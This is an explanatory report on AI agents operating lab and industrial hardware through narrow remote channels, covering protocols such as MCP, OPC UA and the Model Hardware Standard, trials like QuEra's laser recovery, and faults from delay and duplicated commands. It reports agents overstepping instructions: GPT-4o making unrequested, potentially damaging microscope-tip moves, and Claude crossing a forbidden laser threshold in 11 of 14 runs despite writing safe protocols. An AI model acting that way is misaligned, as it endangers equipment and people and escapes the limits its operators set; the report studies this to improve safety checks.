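# AI agents operating physical hardware through narrow remote channels

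## How does a model in the cloud operate a device on a bench or a factory floor?

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It can turn a motor or warm a beaker only when other software converts some of its output into commands for a machine and converts the machine's readings back into text. Engineers call a model used this way an agent when it chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until it reaches a goal or someone stops it. Researchers and companies now use agents to align lasers, move liquids between sample plates and run coating machines. The model often runs in a data centre far from the equipment, and the path between them determines how much anyone can check along the way.

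The device is the instrument or tool that acts on the physical world. A small computer inside or beside it, called the controller, drives its motors, valves or heaters; the model never drives them directly. In a household appliance or a simple lab instrument, the controller is usually a microcontroller, a single chip with little memory that runs one fixed program. In a factory, it is more often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that continuously repeats a short cycle of reading sensors, computing, and setting outputs.

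### One command, out and back

*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek et al., 2025) describes a system built around a Siemens PLC that handles instructions much like "set the heater to 80 degrees", using GPT-5 models in the cloud and smaller models on a local workstation.

Before the operator types anything, the model's instructions include a short list of the variables it may access. One entry gives the name "temperature", an address, and a data type, here a 16-bit whole number. The instructions also give the machine's network address and any login it requires. The model has three tools, which are functions it can request by name. One reads a variable, one overwrites it, and one changes it by an amount or a percentage.

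The model turns the operator's sentence into a tool call containing the name of the write tool, the address, the data type and the value 80. The call follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format by which models call outside tools. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in late 2024 and has since donated it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. The call arrives at the gateway, the computer that translates the model's commands for the device. Here the gateway is a workstation with a cable to the PLC. It runs a driver, software that turns a general request such as "write this value" into the messages a particular device accepts. The driver connects over OPC UA, an industrial communication standard, and writes 80 into the variable.

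Hofmann and colleagues scored only whether the variable ended up with the right value. On a machine with a real heater, the 80 becomes a setpoint, the value the controller has to reach and hold. As in ordinary control engineering, the PLC compares the setpoint with the temperature sensor's reading on every cycle and adjusts the heater's power. It will keep doing this for hours without further input from the model.

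The reading takes the same route in reverse. The driver fetches a value, the gateway returns it as the result of the tool call, and the model's software appends it to the conversation as text. The model then answers the operator or calls another tool.

In this last step, the agent can mistake a successful write for a change in the device. If it reads back the variable it has just written, it gets 80 at once, while the heater is still cold. The actual temperature is in a different variable, which follows the sensor. When Hofmann and colleagues moved their software to a working machine that spray-coats bundles of wire, each process parameter had separate variables for the input and the current state, plus a minimum and a maximum. Even so, the software composes the machine's spoken confirmation, "I increased the speed by 20% and started the process", from the results of the tool calls while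 the robot is still carrying out the job. The confirmation therefore shows that the write succeeded, but not whether the coating came out well.

### What the controller does not receive

The instruction loses information at each stage. The operator may have had a reason for wanting 80 degrees, and the agent may have planned this as the third of five steps, but the tool call includes neither the reason nor the plan, so the gateway never receives them. The write to the PLC then omits the word "temperature" and contains only an address and a number.

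The number in a command has no unit attached. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026), which proposes a command format for very small chips, gives the example of a user who asks for the temperature to go up to 72. A model will sometimes send 72 to a device that expects Celsius. In the proposed format, the gateway gives the model the unit, but the message sent to the device is still short. "Set brightness to 50 percent" takes 19 bytes, compared with roughly 180 for the equivalent MCP message.

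Some links carry a little information about who authorized a command. An OPC UA server, for example, can require a login. But in Hofmann and colleagues' setup, the login is in the model's instructions, so the server receives the same credentials whether or not the model's command matches what the operator wanted. In one trial, the operator asked in text for the speed to go down by 10, and GPT-5 raised it by 10. The PLC accepted the new value because nothing in the write marked it as a mistake.

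Modbus, a simple and common industrial protocol, did not get a secured version until 2018. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) describes adoption of that version as still limited, which is unsurprising because industrial equipment stays in service for so long. In Yang's design, the device assumes by default that the gateway has already authorised anything that arrives on the wire.

### Narrow in both directions

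A channel like this is narrow in the outgoing direction because it accepts few commands. The PLC demonstrator had three tools and four variables. On the coating machine, all the process sequences share a single text variable. The agent writes "Apply Coating" or "Wipe Nozzle" to it, the PLC matches the text to a job number, and the robot runs the job.

When a device accepts only a few commands, someone can list them all and decide which to allow. But those few commands can still have large effects. Two words are enough to start moving a robot arm with a spray nozzle on its end.

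The agent gets little information back from the bench and has to infer its state from a handful of measurements. A reading of 80 degrees could mean a full beaker at the right temperature, an empty beaker, or a probe that has slipped out and is resting against the hot plate. A technician in the room would see the difference immediately. A camera can help if it points the right way. Even with richer equipment, an agent can miss a physical cause. Researchers at the drug company Genentech had to explain to Claude that certain errors came from foam in the samples and that no software change would fix them.

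### Why the device cannot check the agent

The device itself has far too little memory to run a second model that could check, for example, whether heating this sample to 80 degrees makes sense. *LIMITS* (2020), a paper on machine learning for small devices, lists the memory of three popular microcontrollers, and Yang estimates what a bare MCP server needs just to receive tool calls, with no model in it. The model that ran the coating machine is a fair comparison. It is small by current standards, but its 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB at two bytes each, and it needed a data-centre graphics processor.

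| | Program storage | Working memory |
|---|---|---|
| MSP430G2553 microcontroller | 16 kB | 512 bytes |
| ATmega328P microcontroller | 32 kB | 2 kB |
| ESP32 microcontroller | 4 MB | 532 kB |
| Minimal MCP server | 80–120 kB | several tens of kB |
| 8-billion-parameter model | – | about 16 GB for the parameters alone |

The model needs about eight million times the working memory of the ATmega chip. The chip is also far too slow. A model of this type performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word fragment it produces, or about 16 billion in total. The ATmega runs at 16 million clock ticks a second, so even on the generous assumption of one operation per tick, a single word fragment would take around 17 minutes.

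PLCs have more room, from roughly a hundred kilobytes of working memory in small units to some tens of megabytes in large ones, but that is still hundreds of times too little. Timing is a separate obstacle, because a PLC typically finishes its cycle in milliseconds or tens of milliseconds. In *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, dos Reis and Dravid (2026) had five small models operate a simulated electron microscope from a local computer. Four of them took a median of one to three seconds per test, and the fifth took about 42 seconds. A PLC would have gone through a hundred cycles or more in that time. The connection adds little delay by comparison, since Yang measured about 16 milliseconds for a command to reach an ESP32 chip and the reply to return.

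A small controller can still compare a number with a maximum, which takes a few bytes of code. But this check is a fixed rule written in advance, and it cannot determine whether a permitted value is sensible today.

Many laboratory instruments come with an ordinary PC, so memory is less of a problem, but the vendor's software is an obstacle. dos Reis and Dravid report that most vendors' programming interfaces load only inside the vendor's own running program, where an outside program cannot call them, and that many facilities forbid the instrument's PC from making outbound connections. *Model Hardware Standard*, by the software company noze, describes equipment at Carnegie Mellon University that was even more awkward to control. The robot arm accepted commands only as job files placed in a particular folder, the liquid handler could be controlled only through a Windows scripting interface,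 and the plate reader had only a graphical interface, with no programming interface. An owner can build a translator around such products, but adding a check inside them is generally up to the vendor.

That leaves the gateway, an ordinary computer whose owner controls its software. In a well-built system, every command passes through it. A checkpoint is a check that runs on the gateway and can refuse a command before it reaches the device. Yang makes the gateway the only place where trust is decided, and concedes that this gives up layers of protection to keep the chips cheap and simple.

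### Three ways to divide the work

How much passes over the link, and when, depends on the job the agent has.

In stepwise control, the agent decides each action as the work proceeds. Zihao Song, a PhD student at the University of Washington, has an agent supervise qPCR, a procedure that copies a stretch of DNA through repeated heating and cooling. The agent watches the amplification curves rise and stops the run at the right moment. It can respond to unplanned events, but each decision takes seconds, and the experiment depends on the connection staying up.

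In scripted control, the agent writes a fixed program that runs locally without it. Anthropic reports that Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and checked the beam's position through a camera until it could write a script that aligned the laser with a single command. People can read and test such a script before relying on it, and it runs at the speed of the hardware. However, it handles only the conditions the model foresaw, and the model had the same narrow view of the bench when it wrote the script. noze considers this pattern common to all the early projects with Anthropic's standard. That seems a little too broad, since Song's agent stays involved until the end of the run.

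In advisory control, the agent recommends and a person acts. QIAGEN, which makes laboratory equipment, is trying this on an instrument that purifies DNA and RNA. The agent helps staff find a fault and guides them through the recovery. Because the person can see and handle the instrument, they can give the agent far more information about it. They can also refuse a recommendation, but how much that helps depends on whether they check the advice or just follow it.

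A single project can move between these. The laser began under stepwise control and ended under a script.

### The Model Hardware Standard

The Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which Anthropic released as a research preview on 27 August 2026, is the most prominent current attempt to standardise the path from model to device. It grew out of a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. MHS works with models from any company and with any device that has a programming interface. Alek Kemeny of Anthropic told Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, that not all existing equipment has one, and the company is working with manufacturers to build it in.

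The central component is a standard driver, which reduces each device to two types of simple command, read ("get temperature") and write ("set temperature"), and announces the device on the network in a common format so that agents can find it. This resembles the PLC example above, but the description that comes with the device is newer. The driver has tags where the owner writes, in ordinary language, facts that code does not reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm. Owners can write these themselves or let an agent interview them about their equipment. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits the driver will enforce. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* mentions limits on the speed and angles of a robot arm, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents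 that operate machines* (2026) mentions a cap on the strength of a microscope's laser.

An agent can then control the device through MCP, command-line commands, or code files that chain many driver commands together. Anthropic recommends code files for long tasks and for anything that must happen faster than the model can reason.

The list of companies is long, though most entries are plans or trials. Tecan is adding MHS support to its Fluent liquid handlers, and Automata is adding it to its laboratory automation platform. MBF Bioscience is writing a driver for ScanImage, the program that runs laser-scanning microscopes in hundreds of neuroscience laboratories. Amazon Web Services will support MHS in its robotics library, and Hugging Face is adding support to its own. Raspberry Pi has tested a camera driver and is extending support to other products. Universal Robots plans to add MHS support,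 Doosan Robotics is testing MHS on robot arms, and Danaher is "exploring" it.

Anthropic has not opened MHS to the public, and laboratories and manufacturers have to apply for access. On 20 November 2026, the company's announcement still described the open-source release as a future step that would follow more work on the standard and on safety evaluations. noze looked for a public specification two days after the launch and found no text, licence, test suite or written security model. What outsiders know of the design therefore comes from Anthropic and its partners.

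### The older laboratory standards

Laboratories had common languages for instruments well before this. SiLA 2, which the SiLA Consortium governs, dates from 2018. SLAS, a professional society for laboratory automation, describes it as a community-driven standard with automatic discovery of instruments on the network. According to UniteLabs, which builds connectors with it, each instrument offers Features, and each Feature contains Commands (what the instrument can do) and Properties (what it can report). A strict schema fixes the type of every input and output.

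The other main standard is OPC UA LADS (Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard), which SLAS dates to January 2024. It extends OPC UA, the standard in the heater example, to laboratory equipment. According to the OPC Foundation's *General information on LADS and OPC UA*, it describes each device in two views. For a centrifuge, the hardware view covers parts such as the lid, rotor and drive, with their maintenance records, and the functional view covers the sensors, controllers, timers and programs an operator uses. Client software can upload a program and start it, and the device then runs it by itself while reporting the current step and the estimated running time. This process is scripted and involves no language model.

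SiLA 2 and LADS differ from MHS mainly in who is meant to read the description. They specify for a programmer's software exactly which values a command accepts, on the assumption that the programmer has already worked out when to send it. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) say that existing instrument standards in general suit deterministic software better than goal-directed agents whose output varies. An MHS description is written for the model and includes the kind of remark a colleague would make when handing over the machine.

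Agents can also use the older standards, though. Hofmann and colleagues connected five models to OPC UA with three short functions and a list of variables in the prompt. If that experience is typical, connecting a model was never the hard part, and the value of MHS will depend on how good the owners' descriptions are and how reliably the driver keeps to the limits in them.

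## How well have models run real instruments so far?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within a month researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had it running a pipetting robot. In *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023) gave the model four kinds of action: searching the web, running Python code, consulting the robot's manual, and sending a finished program to the robot. They later named the system Coscientist.

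The agent's hardest task was to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms, starting from a plate of stock solutions. The robot's heater-shaker was released after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised its commands. The agent looked up the reactions online, worked out the volumes and wrote a protocol, but it got the heater-shaker's name wrong. After it checked the manual and corrected the name, the protocol ran. Chemical analysis found the intended product of both reactions.

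This showed that an agent could do such a job, though not how reliably. Its choice of starting materials changed from run to run. For safety, Boiko and colleagues tested whether the agent would help a person who asked for something illegal, using 11 prompts about controlled drugs and chemical weapons. It produced synthesis plans for four, and nobody ran them. The test did not cover what the agent might do to a robot or a sample by mistake.

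### An agent that did more than it was told

In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) connected an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it, to AILA, a system they had first described that January. They wrote 100 tasks. About two-thirds used the part of AILA that operates the microscope, and the rest needed only data analysis. Four models tried every task three times, and a task counted as a success only if all three attempts worked. GPT-4o succeeded on 65% of tasks and GPT-3.5 on about 33%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten the other models on written questions about materials science, but it did worse than GPT-4o here, mostly because it kept handing jobs to the wrong part of the system.

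GPT-4o failed in 29% of its 300 attempts, usually because its code did not work. Models have become much better programmers since then, so that part of the result is probably out of date. It is harder to dismiss the 5.7% of attempts, or about 17, in which GPT-4o departed from its instructions. When told only to change the cantilever, the tiny arm that carries the tip, it also made tip movements that could have caused damage. When asked for an image and a friction value, it also carried out steps that nobody had requested.

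Mandal and colleagues call this sleepwalking, and suggest that the agent may be acting from memory instead of following the current instruction. The final answer was sometimes still correct, so a score based only on the answer would not have revealed the problem.

AILA's developers responded by withholding the documentation for the operations most likely to damage the microscope, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, and leaving those to trained people. They considered having a person review risky actions but decided this would slow the system too much. To test the restrictions, they asked AILA to install outside software, and it failed to do so, as they intended. This is better evidence that the restrictions protect the computer than that they protect the microscope's tip.

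### QuEra's laser

The trial with the most data comes from QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers in which lasers control individual atoms. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes a laser that has to stay at an extremely precise frequency. A feedback system keeps the laser "locked" at that frequency using three stacked adjustments: a coarse filter, a finer filter, and a fast element that corrects the remaining error. A large enough disturbance pushes the laser beyond the range of the finer adjustments. Someone then has to sweep the coarse filter past the point where the laser jumps back, ease off, and check the absolute wavelength, because the laser can also settle at a wrong frequency and look locked. This takes an expert 5 to 10 minutes, and at night the expert has had to drive to the lab first.

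QuEra already had a program for this task. According to QuEra's press release (2026), four specialists spent two to three weeks writing it, and it handled only the failures they had thought to list. The program worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt, according to noze's summary of the partners' longer accounts.

The company then gave the problem to Claude, on a dedicated testbed with about $0.7 million of equipment. Claude worked through MHS, within bounds that people had set. It proposed a recovery method, tried it on the laser and revised it based on the result, continuing overnight. noze reports that QuEra divided the work among four fresh copies of the model. One proposed an idea, the next wrote it into the program, the third ran the program on the laser and the last read the log. After hundreds of rounds, the program had changed from a fixed sequence of steps into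 a decision tree. For example, if the frequency has barely moved, the program now adjusts only one or two controls.

QuEra tested the finished program in 100 timed trials of each of seven kinds of disturbance, including a blocked beam, vibration, electrical noise, and small and large jumps in frequency. The program wasn't told what had happened, so it had to identify the type of fault from the instrument readings and choose a recovery. It could report success only if the laser was locked and at the right wavelength. It restored the laser in 695 of 700 trials, or 99.3%. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for faults that left the wavelength unchanged and roughly 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest faults.

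In the five misses, the program did not report success, and the laser was back on target before the next trial began. QuEra blames all five on one condition of the test rig, not on the program's logic, but does not say what the condition was or whether the program or a person restored the lock. Identifying the condition matters because it could be an ordinary fault in another laboratory.

For faults like these, 700 trials put the true success rate between 98.3% and 99.7%, if the trials were independent. The five failures shared a cause, which suggests that the trials were not quite independent and the real range is wider. QuEra also chose the seven kinds of disturbance itself. Unplanned faults partly address that limitation, because the testbed stood in a working laboratory where people walked past. Over the weeks of the pilot, the laser jumped to another frequency 43 times without anyone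 provoking it, and the system recovered it every time.

QuEra points out that Claude wrote and tested the program, which then ran the 700 trials without a model. The 99.3% is therefore strong evidence that an agent can write good control software when it has real hardware to practise on, but it doesn't measure how safely an agent behaves while controlling a laser.

### The tuning work

QuEra's second project is more relevant to that. The quality of the lock depends on 12 feedback settings that affect one another, and no formula gives the best combination. A specialist adjusts them by eye. Claude stayed in the loop throughout the search for better settings, and the system measured the noise across the whole frequency range after each change.

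The agent ran about 12,500 evaluations this way. Some settings made the laser lose its lock, and each time the system detected the loss and returned to the earlier setting. No setting made the laser jump to another frequency. QuEra does not say how many settings broke the lock, so it is unclear how often the agent's choices tested the safety arrangements.

noze gives a different count, 363 experiments in 16 hours. The two figures are compatible if each experiment contained several dozen evaluations. In that case, the model was probably choosing what to try every few minutes while code ran the individual measurements, and 12,500 overstates the number of decisions it made.

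With the new settings, the laser ran for about 19 hours without losing its lock. At the earlier rate of 1.6 losses an hour, about 30 would have been expected. QuEra then used a separate instrument, which Claude had not been able to optimise against, to compare Claude's settings with a specialist's. The two were indistinguishable over most of the frequency range, but the specialist's settings left a resonance near 220 kHz that added noise, and Claude's suppressed it about a thousandfold. Claude later found settings for a second wavelength in one unattended night.

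This comparison is the best-designed part of the trial. An agent that runs thousands of experiments against one measurement can improve the reading more than it improves the laser, and checking with a separate instrument guards against that.

### Where the accounts differ

Anthropic and QuEra give slightly different accounts of the work. Anthropic writes that the agent had control over parts of the laser system inside QuEra's quantum machines, while QuEra says that the work took place on a testbed and that live machines come next. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog essay that compares the two accounts, found two more discrepancies. Anthropic's announcement says that the four specialists spent several months on the old program, while QuEra says two to three weeks. Anthropic also reports that tuning made the lock about ten times quieter, but QuEra reports a factor of five.

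The noise figures may both be right because they measure different things. The tenfold improvement refers to an error voltage inside the feedback loop, which fell from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts according to noze, while QuEra's factor of five refers to the laser's frequency noise. The discrepancy between months and weeks is harder to reconcile, and it affects how much labour the agent seems to have saved. QuEra's figure is safer to use. Both companies report the 99.3% figure.

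Neither QuEra nor noze gives a count of how often people had to step in. QuEra says that engineers reviewed every step and that its laser specialist, Evgeny Ostroumov, more than once stopped the agent from pursuing something that looked right but was wrong. noze says that Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware and sometimes paused overnight to wait for approval.

### Who decides to change the experiment?

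Another team, at Carnegie Mellon, used an agent to measure a dose-response curve, which shows how strongly a sample reacts at different concentrations. A pipetting robot diluted the sample step by step across a plate, an arm carried the plate to a reader, and software fitted a curve to the readings. The team used a coloured dye in place of a drug.

In the first run, the most concentrated wells, at 200 micrograms per millilitre, saturated the reader, and the curve's R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) fell below 0.9. As both noze and *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* recount, the agent discarded the plate, took a fresh one, lowered the top concentration to 100 and ran the experiment again. It accepted the second curve, and it did not ask anyone at any stage.

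A competent technician would probably have done the same. The agent also stayed within its instructions, because the team had designed the workflow for it to judge the curve and adjust the range. According to the blog essay, there is no account of where that permission ended, such as how many plates the agent could use or which settings it could change. A discarded plate of dye costs very little. Discarding a plate that holds the last of a patient's sample is a different kind of decision, even though the commands to the robot arm are identical.

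In Zihao Song's qPCR experiment at the University of Washington, a person makes this sort of decision. According to the blog essay, the agent monitors the run and asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher says stop, the agent ends the reaction and has the instrument hold the sample at 4 °C. Both laboratories used MHS, so the difference came from how each team set up its workflow.

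Genentech's trial fell between the two. Claude had to find good pipetting speeds and chose about 140 microlitres per second for water and about 10 for a protein solution. noze reports that Genentech's automation experts considered both values reasonable. Claude also recovered by itself when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip, but people had to step in to deal with bubbles.

Retellings can also leave out human involvement. At Tetsuwan Scientific, which runs an automated biology laboratory, a camera spotted bubbles in a reagent. In Anthropic's version, as the blog essay describes it, the agent found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. In Tetsuwan's version, the system also messaged a human operator, who carried the plate to the centrifuge and later brought it back. Both versions are true, but a reader would count no human interventions in the first and at least two in the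 second.

### Large facilities and simulated laboratories

Agents also work on much larger machines. The Advanced Light Source at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory sends electrons around a ring at nearly the speed of light to produce X-rays for about 1,700 experiments a year. NVIDIA's *AI Copilot Keeps Berkeley’s X-Ray Particle Accelerator on Track* describes an assistant there that sends requests to Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT and writes Python code to solve problems, either by itself or with a person in the loop. NVIDIA makes the processor that the assistant runs on, so this is a supplier's description. It shows that a major facility trusts an agent with real work, but not how much of that work the agent does without a person, which matters more for safety.

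*Autonomous Laboratory Agent via Customized Domain-Specific Language Model and Modular AI Interface* (Diao, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) describes small models on consumer hardware running a microscope that resolves single atoms. The models interpret the request and plan the experiment, and separate fixed software verifies each command. Diao and colleagues report that the system kept the microscope stable under difficult conditions at room temperature. This suggests that an agent for a single instrument does not need a frontier model in a data centre, at least when other software checks its commands.

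The highest success rate for an agent comes from a virtual laboratory. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could write protocols for mixing colours there. The agent could read descriptions of the devices and tasks, write a protocol, and submit it to software that checked, for example, whether every value was within range. It produced a correct protocol on the first attempt in 63 of 65 trials (97%). The most complicated prompt took about three minutes and cost 50 cents.

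One of the two failures was a missing line of code. In the other, the agent mixed the colours without first fetching a beaker. That mistake is harmless in a simulation, but on a real bench the robot would have dispensed the liquid onto whatever was underneath.

The trial also shows that results depend heavily on how success is defined. In a separate test, the agent had to plan how to weigh a vial, and Angelopoulos and colleagues scored all ten attempts as correct, even though they mention that the agent had assumed the balance did not need zeroing. This is a small imprecision in a planning exercise, but a balance that has drifted will give a wrong weight with no error message. They say the main source of errors overall was the agent making assumptions when it could have asked. When they gave it a tool for asking questions, it asked about gaps in a request before starting. Their system also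 requires a person to approve every action that changes something, so even on real hardware the agent would not have been acting alone.

### A trial that counted violations

Almost all these numbers measure whether the system completed a task, usually one its builders chose. *I gave Claude a laser*, a LessWrong post by an experimental physicist, is a rare exception. The physicist connected Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, to a power supply, a light meter and a laser diode from a $7 ten-pack. The diode glows faintly at low current and starts to lase, emitting a bright beam, above a threshold of about 12 milliamps.

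Claude did well when it had a target to reach. Asked for 5 milliwatts of light, it got within 1.3% in all three runs. The physicist then asked it to estimate the diode's lasing threshold without letting the diode lase. The post's tables list 14 runs (the text says 13), and the diode lased in 11 of them. Claude tended to take large steps to locate the threshold roughly and then refine its estimate, which is efficient but guarantees crossing the threshold.

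Stronger warnings made little difference, even one about the risk to the eyes of people in the room. In six runs, Claude had to write a safe protocol before starting, and it wrote sensible protocols but followed none of them. In one, it warned specifically against coarse steps, then took a first step of 50 milliamps, about four times the threshold.

In two of the three runs without lasing, Claude avoided it only by accident. In one of these, it had left the voltage at zero, so the diode stayed dark while it raised the current setting to 2.2 amps. The one real success came when the prompt gave the usual range for the threshold, the right voltage, and a light level not to exceed. Claude then raised the current in steps of 1 milliamp or less and stopped before the diode lased.

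The physicist concludes that safety instructions in a prompt do not work unless they include specific numbers. This goes a little further than the data, because most wordings were tested only once and another prompt with the same light limit still led to three violations in a single run. Newer models may also do better. But whichever wording was best, the basic finding holds that a model can reach a target precisely and still break the rule attached to the task.

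The trials look quite different when sorted by what they say about safety:

| Trial | Did a model choose the actions in the counted runs? | Task success | Safety events counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, microscope | Yes | 65% of tasks (GPT-4o) | Departures from instructions: 5.7% of attempts |
| QuEra, recovery | No | 695 of 700 | False reports of success: 0 |
| QuEra, tuning | Yes | No lock losses in 19 hours afterwards | Frequency jumps: 0 in about 12,500 evaluations |
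| Angelopoulos and colleagues, simulation | Yes | 63 of 65 | None |
| *I gave Claude a laser*, forbidden threshold | Yes | 1 genuine success | Violations: 11 of 14 runs |

### What a safety trial would have to count

The obvious first measurements are the number of refused commands, the total number of commands, and what each refused command would have done. A low number of refusals may mean that the agent behaved well or that the limits were too loose to catch anything. In the diode trial, the tool that set the current accepted any value from 0 up to 5 amps, roughly 400 times the threshold, so every violation was a permitted command. A trial therefore also needs a separate measurement of whether something unsafe happened, such as the light meter on the physicist's bench.

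Near misses should be counted too, including runs that stayed safe by accident. AILA moved the microscope tip without being asked, which is useful for the next laboratory to know whether or not the tip survived. If the diode runs were scored only on whether the diode lased, the run with the voltage at zero would score as well as the one in which Claude noticed the danger and stopped.

Whenever a person corrects the agent, restarts a device or carries a plate across the room, the trial should record what happened and what the agent would have done otherwise. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* recommends this, along with a list of all excluded runs. It also recommends deliberate tests with conflicting actions, out-of-date readings and revoked access, with the results for each type of test reported out of that type's total. Carnegie Mellon's team ran similar tests when it induced six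 faults, and the system blocked all six.

However, even if the faults were a fair sample, six successes out of six are too few to rule out a system that misses 39% of them. For larger trials, after *n* runs with no violation, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. QuEra's 700 trials without a false report of success put the rate of such reports below about 1 in 230. Showing that an agent breaks a limit less than once in 1,000 runs would take about 3,000 runs without a violation, and the count would have to restart after any substantial change to the model or the prompt. This is feasible for a laser that recovers in seconds, but much less so for an experiment that takes a day and uses up its sample.

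Finally, the trial needs the same counts for people. Technicians also break microscope tips and forget to zero balances, and QuEra's specialist overlooked a resonance. QuEra compares its program with an expert on speed but gives no success rate for the expert, so we can't tell whether five misses in 700 is better or worse than the expert would do.

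## What can go wrong between the model and the device?

Most of the mistakes in those trials came from the agent's own choices, such as a first step of 50 milliamps or a forgotten beaker. But an agent that chooses well can still do damage if its commands arrive late or twice, or if it works from old readings. Engineers have dealt with unreliable links between computers and machines for decades, and most of the remedies take little work. A language model makes some of the faults worse, mainly because it is slow and tends to retry when a tool returns an error.

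### Delay

Suppose a heater warms a sample by 2 degrees a second, and the sample must stay below 100 degrees. The agent reads the temperature and switches the heater on or off, and each turn takes 6.5 seconds. These numbers are illustrative, but the turn time is realistic. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that act in the physical world, says a general-purpose model takes seconds per decision, multiplied by the number of calls the agent makes.

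At 85 degrees the agent leaves the heater on, which looks reasonable because the sample is 15 degrees below the 100-degree limit. By the next turn the sample has warmed 13 degrees to 98. Switching the heater off then keeps the sample under the limit, but if a message is lost and the agent has to wait another turn, the sample reaches 111.

A thermostat in the heater's own controller, checking ten times a second, is at most a tenth of a second late, so it overshoots by 0.2 degrees. (A real heating element stays hot for a while after the power goes off, which adds some overshoot in both cases.)

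Even the figure of 98 is optimistic, because it assumes that a command takes effect as soon as a new reading comes in. In practice, the model spends most of the turn processing the reading, so the switch-off it chooses on seeing 98 arrives when the sample is already at 111, even though no message was lost. The age of the observation when the action takes effect is therefore what matters, and *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* recommends that researchers report it. Unlike the model's response time, this age includes the time for sensing, communication and queuing.

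To stay safe, the agent would have to plan two turns ahead. Leaving the heater on at a reading of *R* is safe only if *R* + 2 × 13 is no more than 100, so the agent would have to switch it off at any reading above 74. Allowing for one lost message lowers the limit to 61. An agent could follow this rule, but not while holding a sample at 95.

The physical process therefore sets the deadline, as *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) points out for process plants. A reasonable test is how long the quantity would take to move from its normal value to its limit if nobody intervened. If that is less than several of the agent's slowest turns, the control loop has to run locally. This applies to loops that control the temperature of a small heater, the pressure in a closed vessel, the position of a motor, the force of a gripper and the lock on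 QuEra's laser. An agent can still choose the heater's setpoint or decide when a reaction has run long enough. The tutorial describes cloud models as suitable for batch work and slow supervision, where each decision can take tens of seconds, and leaves fast regulation to conventional control.

Other work divides the tasks in much the same way. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of models in control systems, finds the literature converging on heavy reasoning in the cloud and time-critical action near the device. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) goes further, though for computing resources and not physical equipment. Its model produces one configuration per request and is not involved while a fast, deterministic controller applies it. The drawback is that the model gets feedback only after a whole run, as a measured outcome.

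The two speeds can be far apart, as in one quantum physics laboratory. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 that runs experiments on trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in place by electric fields. The experiments need timing to the nanosecond. The agent writes a program and submits it through a server that contains no real-time logic, and the laboratory's control hardware handles all the timing.

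Delay is also easy to miss in testing. According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, some simulators pause while the model chooses an action. A simulated heater would then stay at 85 however long the agent took, so the success rate would reflect how well the agent decides but not whether it decides in time.

### Lost acknowledgements

An agent tells a pump to add 5 mL to an empty vessel that holds 10 mL. The pump does so, but its reply never arrives. After a few seconds the gateway reports a timeout, and the agent sends the command again. If the second reply is also lost and the agent sends the command a third time, the pump will have delivered 15 mL and the vessel will have overflowed by 5 mL.

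An agent that receives no reply cannot tell whether the command or the reply was lost, and waiting longer does not settle it. Resending is correct if the command was lost, but if only the reply was lost, resending repeats the command and can cause a spill. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, which draws on agents at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. They point out that the equipment may have accepted a request even if no reply arrives, so the agent's software should check with the service that carries out the work before resubmitting. They also say that a cancellation should not count as complete until something confirms it.

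The network library, the driver, the agent's software and the model itself can all trigger retries. If three of these each try three times, one command can go out 27 times. Retrying a failed query to the model is mostly harmless because nothing moves until a tool call goes out, and Du and colleagues recommend it. But repeating a motor command can make a physical fault worse, for example by driving a jammed arm harder into the obstruction.

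One remedy for duplicated commands is to send target values instead of increments. "Set the speed to 60" has the same result however many times it arrives, but "increase the speed by 20%", sent twice, raises it by 44%. Hofmann and colleagues gave their agent both kinds of tools.

To reach a target, a controller has to compare it with a current value. A heater already has a temperature sensor to provide that value. For the pump, "add 5 mL" becomes "bring the total to 5 mL", so the controller has to keep a running total. Someone has to reset that total whenever a new vessel goes in. If the controller loses power and the total returns to zero, a repeated command pumps another 5 mL. A scale under the vessel would avoid this, but it may well cost more than the pump's controller.

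Targets also don't protect against messages that arrive out of order. If the agent sets a heater to 80 degrees and then to 60, a delayed copy of the first command can set it back to 80.

Numbered commands deal with both problems. The sender gives each command a number, and the controller stores the number of the last command it carried out, together with its reply. When the same number arrives again, the controller repeats the stored reply and does nothing else. It discards any command with a lower number as out of date. For a single sender, this takes perhaps a dozen bytes, which even the ATmega chip has room for.

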